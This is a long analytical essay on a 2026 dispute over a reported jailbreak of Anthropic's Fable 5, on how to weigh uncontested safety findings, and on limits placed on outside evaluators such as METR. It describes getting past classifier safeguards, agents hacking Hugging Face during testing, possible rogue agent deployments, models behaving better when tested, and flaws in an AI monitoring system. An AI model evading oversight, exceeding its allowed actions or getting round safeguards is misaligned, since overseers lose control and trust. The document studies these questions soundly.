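Unlike a developer with no access to the evidence, Anthropic could test the report's claims and answer them. But it could not be sure that it had the right document, or that officials had nothing else from the NSA or the five other companies. Its reply on 12 June may have answered Amazon well and still missed part of the government's case.

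The experts who signed the letter were in a weaker position because they had not read the paper. They relied on descriptions of it and on their own experience with these models. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the reported results can be reproduced with other commercial and open models. Their opinion is relevant to what AI models can generally do, but it is weak evidence about the paper's contents, regardless of how many experts signed.

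Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. That makes her account valuable, but Anthropic chose her as a reader, and no second outsider could check whether she had left out something important. The members of Congress asked Lutnick for the red-team reports and the identities of everyone who helped prepare them. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the government's concern and a chance to fix the problem, and offered to meet in a classified setting if necessary.

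### The government's case

Officials could base their case on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had kept the first Mythos model from the public because of its abilities, and only safeguards separated Fable 5 from the same abilities. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past those safeguards within days of the launch, foreign adversaries could too. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials also had an answer to the complaint that they had singled out one company. One told Axios that other developers' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

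The need for speed is also a reasonable argument for a short pause while someone checks the evidence. Officials could not know on Friday how far the technique might extend, and a few days without a model do less lasting harm than an attack on a bank.

The other half of the government's case is about Anthropic's conduct. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks gave this account under his own name, but he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is at least partly second-hand. An unnamed official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Another said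 that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic's public statement supports part of this. The company did not accept that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and it warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. So it probably did decline to withdraw the model voluntarily. It is much less certain that Anthropic also refused to fix the problem. A source close to the company denies this and says that officials gave no details at first. Anthropic could hardly have built and tested a new filter in 90 minutes, so withdrawing the model was in practice the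 only way to meet a demand to fix or withdraw it that afternoon.

Officials were also inconsistent about how Anthropic could end the restrictions. On Friday, one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. On Saturday, Sacks said that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. By Monday, a source familiar with the administration's thinking had suggested to Axios that a change of attitude might be enough if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic could attempt a patch, but it could do nothing about the government's systems, and experts widely doubt that anyone can make a model impossible to jailbreak.

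### What each party stood to gain or lose

Amazon had a lot to lose from a false alarm, which makes it more likely that its concern was sincere. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to add up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Fortune (2026) attributed more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter to Anthropic. Amazon also hosts Anthropic's models and sells the company computing power. In April, Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to the prospectus described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

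However, Amazon had conflicting interests. It both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, as the think tank CEPA notes, and as a cloud company with government customers it had reason to be seen raising the alarm early. Even if Amazon honestly reported a real bypass, officials could have overestimated what it made possible. Readers who knew the source only as a "trusted partner" could not weigh any of this.

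Anthropic had commercial reasons to play the finding down. Herrera and Nolan report that it had just raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and had filed to list its shares. Fable 5 was its newest product, and a long shutdown would have helped rivals such as OpenAI and Google.

The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic for months. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. He denied any link between the earlier disputes and the export controls, and no document shows one. But Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that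 the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives.

Moussouris's company advises on handling software flaws, and its clients, like other defenders, benefit from capable models. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order she criticised. Administration officials dismissed her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics have no bearing on her description of the tests, and officials with a copy of the paper could have given detailed corrections if that description was wrong.

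### The claim of Chinese access

On 13 June, Albergotti (2026) reported a second possible reason for the order in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. One person familiar with the matter said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which organisation this was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Tom's Hardware soon wrote in its headline that a Chinese group "had reportedly accessed" the model, although the source had spoken only of a suspicion.

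The Washington Post then published a more specific story, also based on anonymous sources and summarised in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Glasswing, and later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. Other press accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic confirmed that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, and said Anthropic did so quickly. According to the Post, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Post disclosed in the story that its owner is Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman.

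This may be the incident behind the claim of Chinese access, but nobody has confirmed that, and a company with suspected ties to China is different from a Chinese group that has used the model. Still, a dispute over access would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected partners. Restricting Mythos 5 would make more sense if officials had lost confidence in how Anthropic chose those partners. They would then have been acting partly on a concern that Anthropic says they never raised in the talks about the jailbreak.

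### The retests and the end of the controls

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but talks on Monday 15 June did not resolve the dispute. Officials still believed there were ways to disable some of the safeguards, according to three people briefed on the matter who were cited in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude*.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and extended this to their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. In a letter seen by reporters, he wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged and kept the right to alter the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how Anthropic had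 dealt with Amazon's concerns.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic published its fuller account of the evidence the same day, after reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic had checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. Several less capable models found the same flaws. Anthropic tested eight other models on the single exploit demonstration, and all eight reproduced it. They were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

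This comparison is the best public evidence that the finding gave attackers little they did not already have. It also undercuts the argument that Fable 5 needed special treatment because of Mythos's abilities, since the technique drew out nothing that weaker models lacked. But Anthropic ran the comparison and had a strong interest in the result, and its summary omits the prompts, the number of attempts and how much help each model needed. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders cannot check whether a determined attacker could have taken it further.

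Amazon could be right that it bypassed a safeguard and Anthropic could still be right that the bypass was minor, given how Anthropic says its filters work. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones slip through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got into the margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities behind it.

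Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It does not say how many attempts or variations that figure is based on. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not give a rate. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was right about the drawback, but Anthropic did block this technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that a filter tuned to one known method does nothing about methods nobody has found yet.

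When the new filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration. If the comparison is sound, the older model may be able to give the user much the same help. The filter met the government's demand for a fix but probably didn't make these flaws much harder to find.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". A favourable verdict from the department that issued the order would matter, especially on the old safeguards, which Amazon had bypassed. But Anthropic reported it in one sentence, without scores or a description of the tests. Lutnick's public comment was vaguer. He said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's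 *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. It still warned investors in its October prospectus that the government could take similar action again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

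## How much should a finding be believed when nobody has contested it?

When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5, hardly anyone outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government had read the report behind the order. Outsiders often have to judge safety findings they haven't read. They may believe a finding because they trust whoever produced it, because someone else got the same result, or because a person with the skill and motive to refute it tried and failed.

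Trust in a source depends on its record and its interests. The record has to include false alarms as well as correct warnings, since a tester who calls every model dangerous will never miss a dangerous one. Interests affect how readily a source raises a false alarm. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, for example, gave Amazon a reason not to raise one. But even a sincere tester can misjudge how serious a flaw is.

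Once a developer's staff have reproduced an attack, it may no longer matter to them who reported it. The same is true of outsiders who can run the attack themselves or who trust someone who has. But reproducing a result confirms only that result. All eight models that Anthropic tried reproduced the exploit demonstration from Amazon's report, so few people doubted that it worked. The dispute was over how much the flaw would help an attacker, and running the demonstration again on Fable 5 could not settle that.

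A challenger with the full evidence can also test a finding's interpretation by looking for scoring errors, missing defences or a more innocent explanation. If the finding holds up, its source matters little, even when the method is too dangerous for the public to repeat. But this is true only if the challenger also had enough time and a reason to look hard. A finding gains no support from the silence of people who never saw the report.

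### An example with invented numbers

Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a new model has a severe flaw. They receive an alarming report of a kind that is four times as likely to appear if the model has a severe flaw as if it doesn't. To update their estimate, they multiply the odds by four, a factor statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. The report has more than tripled the probability of a severe flaw, but one is still unlikely.

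| Evidence (all numbers invented) | Probability of a severe flaw |
|---|---|
| Before any report | 5% |
| One alarming report | 17% |
| Two independent reports | 46% |
| Six independent reports | over 99% |
| Six callers repeating one report | 17% |
| One report, after which weaker models reproduce the result | 3% |

If each report multiplies the odds by four, six independent reports multiply them by 4,096, but six callers who have all read the same report add no evidence to it, however senior they are. So it matters a great deal whether the five other companies that officials mentioned in June had tested Fable 5 themselves. Teams that worked separately but used the same prompts or scoring software would add some evidence, but less than fully independent teams.

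The last row assumes that weaker models already in public use produce the same result, and that this is eight times more likely if the flaw is not severe. The odds of a severe flaw fall from 4:19 to 1:38, or about 3%, which is lower than before the report arrived. The finding has been reproduced, but it is now less alarming because a severe flaw should unlock something that weaker models lack.

The same arithmetic shows how much knowing the source matters. Suppose officials think an unnamed source is equally likely to be a careful tester or a rival with a motive to exaggerate. Either would raise the alarm in 80% of cases where the flaw is severe. The careful tester would also raise it in 4% of cases where the flaw is not severe, and the rival in 36%. On average, the report is still four times as likely if the flaw is severe as if it is not, so the probability that the flaw is severe is still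 17%. If officials then learn who the source is, that probability rises to 51% for the careful tester or falls to about 10% for the rival.

Suppose a laboratory that officials trust then runs its own test of severity, and gets a result that is 100 times more likely if the flaw is severe than if it is not. The probability that the flaw is severe becomes 99% if the report came from the careful tester and 92% if it came from the rival. Knowing who made the report now changes the probability by seven percentage points, down from about 40 before the test.

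### When a repeated result is still wrong

Repeating a test with the same software also repeats the software's mistakes. In one automated red-teaming run described in *Agentic Security* (2026), the software reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, which the scorer miscounted because it only looked for certain words. According to *Agentic Security*, scorers of this type flag roughly 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies, a likelihood ratio of three. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, only about 14% of the successes such a scorer reports are real. Another laboratory using the same software would probably get a similar total and could mistake it for confirmation.

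A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend more on the scoring rule than on the model or the attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured one class of attack as 96% successful under one rule and 2.7% under another.

Even accurate scores may measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things, which depends on the attacks in scope, the number of attempts allowed and the definition of success. They liken the usual practice to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Most of them work at Microsoft, which sells AI products, but a reader can check the argument without trusting them. The argument means that, in a release decision, a developer's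 claim to have halved the jailbreak rate is uninformative until readers know that both tests counted the same thing.

### What a clean result can establish

When testers try repeatedly and never succeed, their failures can put an upper limit on the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 300 attempts without a success, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

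Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a drug trial records no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of drug trials, warns that recording no side effects does not prove a drug harmless. It advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI models. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, puts the harm rate below 0.57%. This is useful for common problems. For example, it shifts the odds towards a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts would pass the test 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes nearly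 3,000 prompts, or nearly 30,000 if the model misbehaves once in 10,000.

Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, concludes that tests that find no failures can be strong evidence against frequent harms but very weak evidence against rare, catastrophic ones. A single reproduced failure shows that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no number of clean tests can rule out.

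Developers tend to report red-teaming in hours, and the 3/*n* rule does not work for hours. An hour may contain one attempt or a hundred. More importantly, the attempts are not independent, because a skilled attacker uses each reply to choose the next prompt. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial. If testers spend 3,000 hours on a model without success, counting each hour as an attempt would put the success rate below 0.1%. If those hours made up 30 campaigns of 100 hours each, the upper limit would be about 10% per campaign.

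Even separate campaigns may overlap if the testers learned the same techniques and miss the same weaknesses. Statisticians allow for overlap among prompts by dividing the number of prompts, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. Developers may also repair safeguards during testing, in which case the early attempts tested a different system from the later ones.

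The attackers who arrive after launch will differ from the testers in skill and motive, and there may be far more of them. If each attacker had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 500 would almost certainly succeed, and could then publish the method. Anthropic's thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak are therefore good evidence that one was hard to find, but they aren't enough to calculate the probability that someone will find one after launch.

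A high block rate needs similar care. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts. The remaining risk depends on how many attempts an attacker gets before Anthropic notices, and on whether the technique tends to fail on the same requests every time.

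Testers who fail to find a weakness can show that this is evidence of its absence by also testing a positive control, which is a model already known to have the weakness. In Kaur's example, a procedure breaks an unsafe model in 90% of campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the procedure broke the acceptable model 85% of the time, the factor would be only 1.5. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish the success rate against them. That rate could largely replace the tester's name, which mainly helps readers guess how skilled the tester is. However, the rate may overstate how well the tester would do against the real target if that model recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

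### Does naming the source improve the evidence?

Other fields have tested changes in who pays for a check, who can verify it and who learns the checker's name. The most striking results come from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit environmental audits. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. The regulator certified the auditors and could strike them off for false reports, so nobody was anonymous to the decision-maker.

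Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers made these changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the 24,000 that other plants reported paying, which was usually too little to cover the measurements.
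- They had independent engineers repeat 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched the engineers'.

They also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system. For one important air pollutant, the auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes, meaning they wrongly showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement reduced false passes by about 80%. Plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate readings.

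Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new ones. An auditor's name was therefore a poor guide to whether a reading was true. The regulator would have learned more from knowing who paid for the reading and whether anyone might check it.

This is a warning for frontier AI, where developers mostly choose their own outside testers. Developers cannot tell from it which reform to copy, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not fully separate their effects. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors. A second team can remeasure the same chimney for a modest fee, whereas experts may disagree about what a dangerous result would look like in an AI model.

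*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined randomised trials in which medical journals told some reviewers that authors or fellow reviewers would learn their names. Named reviewers wrote slightly better reviews, by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24). They were also less likely to recommend rejection, with an odds ratio of 0.56, although this result varied considerably between trials. At that ratio, if anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting 40% of papers, named reviewers would recommend rejecting about 27%. Nobody knows which group judged papers more accurately, because none of the trials compared these recommendations with the quality of the published research.

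Individual trials of naming peer reviewers had different results. At the *British Medical Journal*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to be anonymous or known to the author (*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, 1999). Naming reviewers made no important difference to the quality of reviews, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that promotes open publishing in biology, but more reviewers declined the job. In a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, signed reviews were 5.5% better than unsigned ones, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*. They were also more courteous and more likely to favour publication, according to *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*.

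Journals can publish a review without naming the reviewer. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied 18,525 reviews at five journals before and during a pilot that published them. Publication did not significantly reduce willingness to review. By contrast, when the *British Medical Journal* told some reviewers that it might post their signed reviews online, there was no important gain in quality and possibly fewer people were willing to review, according to EASE's *Open peer review* (2011). This gives some support to releasing an evaluator's evidence even when there is a good reason to withhold the evaluator's name.

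In all these trials, the journal's editors knew who the reviewers were. An editor could allow for a reviewer's feud with an author, or stop using someone who was often wrong. The trials are therefore relevant to hiding a source from the developer or the public, but they did not test hiding it from the decision-maker as well.

Accounting provides another test, because several countries now require audit firms to name the partner who led each company's audit. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found signs of better audits in Britain after partners had to sign, along with higher fees. But *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues) detected no substantial change in audit quality when the Netherlands introduced a similar rule.

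In the United States, the rule took effect in 2017, and partners' names appear on a separate form. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose in the first year. In a before-and-after comparison like this, a general trend can look like an effect of the rule. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, therefore added comparison groups, including companies that had already named their partners voluntarily. They found no significant effect on eight of nine measures of quality. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had named partners early, but not significantly relative to another group.

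Naming auditors may also make them defensive. Abbott, Boland and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting*, found that after the US rule on naming audit partners, auditors more often warned that a company might not survive, and more of those warnings were false alarms. A named AI evaluator could also warn too readily, since missing a danger would probably hurt its reputation more than giving an unnecessary warning. If so, its warnings would deserve less weight than an unnamed evaluator's, and its clean results would deserve more.

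Naming had small and inconsistent effects in these fields, while the Gujarat package of independent payment and checking had a large one. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Gujarat's auditors were widely fabricating data and so had much more room to improve than British or American accountants.

### The case against requiring a challenge

A source who expects a powerful opponent to read and attack the finding may tone it down or keep quiet. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) note in *The present and future of peer review* that signed reviews may be less critical, particularly of influential researchers, and that fear of retaliation probably affects junior and less privileged reviewers most. An AI researcher who needs a developer's goodwill for a job or for access to models has a similar reason to be careful. Requiring sources to be named could therefore prevent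 true warnings that nobody else can give.

This is a good reason to keep a source anonymous, but a weaker reason to exempt the finding from challenge. A developer can usually test a jailbreak without knowing who found it. Challenging a finding is harder when the evidence itself would identify the source, or when the finding rests on someone's judgment and the developer cannot ask whether that person has a conflict of interest.

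A more serious objection is that a dangerous model may remain in use while the parties argue. Kaur sets out a standard decision rule for this. If leaving an unsafe model in use would be *L* times as bad as needlessly withholding a safe one, the model should stay in use only while the odds that it is unsafe are below 1/*L*. In the invented example, the probability that the model is unsafe is 17% after one uncontested report, so withdrawing it makes sense if *L* is more than about five. After weaker models reproduce the result, *L* would have to exceed 38.

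By this reasoning, officials can be right to act on a finding they do not yet believe. A brief pause does little harm, so *L* is high and a modest probability is enough. Each further week offline adds to the harm to users and the developer, but also gives everyone more time to check the evidence. If an official sets *L* at 100, the model would have failed the rule even before the report arrived, when the probability was 5%. That official's objection is to the launch itself and has little to do with the report.

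A developer's challenge can also discredit a true finding. The developer has more staff and computing power than most evaluators, controls access to the model and may hold the only complete logs. It can raise dozens of technical objections that a small nonprofit has no time to answer. The more often a developer could discredit a true finding, the less its rebuttal counts as evidence that a finding is false.

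Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer discredits 80% of false alarms and 10% of true ones. An alarm with a 17% probability of being true rises to 49% if it survives the challenge and falls to 3% if the developer discredits it. If the developer is powerful enough to discredit 60% of true alarms as well, the challenge changes the probability much less, raising it to only 30% if the alarm survives and lowering it to only 14% if the developer appears to rebut it.

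A neutral expert avoids the developer's conflict of interest, but one expert may not be enough. Aczel and colleagues cite an analysis of 45 studies in which two reviewers' ratings of the same paper had an average correlation of only 0.34. Rebuttals deserve the most weight when they rest on work that other people can repeat. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models only partly met this standard, because outsiders could not rerun it without the prompts.

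## Who controls what an outside evaluator may publish?

A developer can keep the details of its own tests private, and it can also limit what other people publish about its models, including evaluators who work under their own names. It has four main ways to do this:

- A confidentiality contract forbids the evaluator to reveal what it learns from the developer. Under a strict one, the evaluator cannot publish its findings at all.
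- A redaction right lets the developer remove particular information from a report, usually anything that is not already public. The evaluator writes the rest.
- An approval right covers the whole report. The evaluator cannot publish until the developer accepts the text, so the developer can bargain over the conclusions or block the report.
- Control of future access works without any contract. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to see the next unreleased model has a reason not to offend it.

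METR has worked under all four.

### From confidential pilots to a public report

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described tests by the Alignment Research Center, of which METR was then a part. METR later said publicly that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, as some people had thought. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the results would inform deployment. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that the testers could not fine-tune the model and had not seen the final version. Readers therefore knew who had tested GPT-4 and some of the limits of the test, but METR would have had no right to tell them if it had disagreed with OpenAI's summary.

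Confidentiality also limits which of an evaluator's staff can check its work. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's answers. This protects the developer but leaves fewer colleagues who could notice a mistake.

By 2026 METR had negotiated much more freedom. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

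METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve, although companies had required approval of METR's evaluation reports in some earlier arrangements. METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

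METR said in its announcement that the companies "had no editorial control" (quoted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*). That is accurate if editorial control means power over the text and conclusions. But the companies could remove or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR noted a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

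Any company could also leave the project without public notice before it approved the use of its information. This can bias a report even if nobody edits it. If five companies joined such a project and the one with the worst results left, readers would get an accurate report on the other four, with no sign that a fifth had taken part. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

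### What redactions remove

METR's later reports in 2026 had different redaction terms, even when the developer was the same. In July, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe the terms in detail, and they do so in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

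OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets, so readers can see where they are relying on the researchers' interpretation. The researchers also state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

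Other changes are harder to see. After OpenAI commented on the draft, the researchers made corrections and adjusted its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stand by their claims, but a change of emphasis can matter in a 91-page report because many readers will stop after the summary.

OpenAI also influenced the report before it was written, because the parties had to agree on its scope. The investigation covered seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Six resembled questions that METR had previously proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be effective. These topics matter more for a future release than a reconstruction of one attack. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's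 bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises OpenAI for dictating the terms and limiting the investigation to a single week. The agreed period was actually two and a half weeks, though nearly all the material the researchers reviewed came from the final week.

OpenAI gave the researchers more access than it had first offered. They expected to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied much more complete records for the last visit. Showing a draft to the developer can therefore improve the evidence as well as soften the wording.

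Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers cannot judge how much is missing. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

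Anthropic's redactions to a November report were heavier but more visible. Between mid-August and late October, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own AI research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The report also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

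Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster, increasing the danger that worried METR. Publishing an effective research method could have that effect. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions prevent a danger and which only protect its business.

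The missing evidence matters particularly here because METR acknowledged that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, and outside experts who might have interpreted it differently could not see it. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could still criticise Anthropic publicly. After comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, it said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

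Redactions can mislead readers even if a company makes every one in good faith. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence that AI research is speeding up dangerously and ten that it is not. The alarming evidence is likely to show which methods work, so the company may remove eight of those ten pieces as trade secrets and only two of the reassuring ones. Readers then see two alarming pieces and eight reassuring ones, although the company removed nothing for being unfavourable. An evaluator who is allowed to describe the redactions can warn readers that the remaining evidence is not representative.

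Someone outside the company can also check whether its redactions are reasonable. Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. METR (2026) then assessed the public version's redactions, considering their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's, and whether the missing material was important. This gives the public an outside assessment of redactions it cannot check itself.

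### The influence of future access

Unlike the plants' auditors in Gujarat, METR does not depend on fees from the companies it checks. But it needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model, as any outside evaluator does. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, only three of which were done without the developer's involvement. All three concern DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

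METR and Redwood also used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI during the six days of the Hugging Face investigation. Social ties add to this dependence. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Most people with the necessary skills have such ties.

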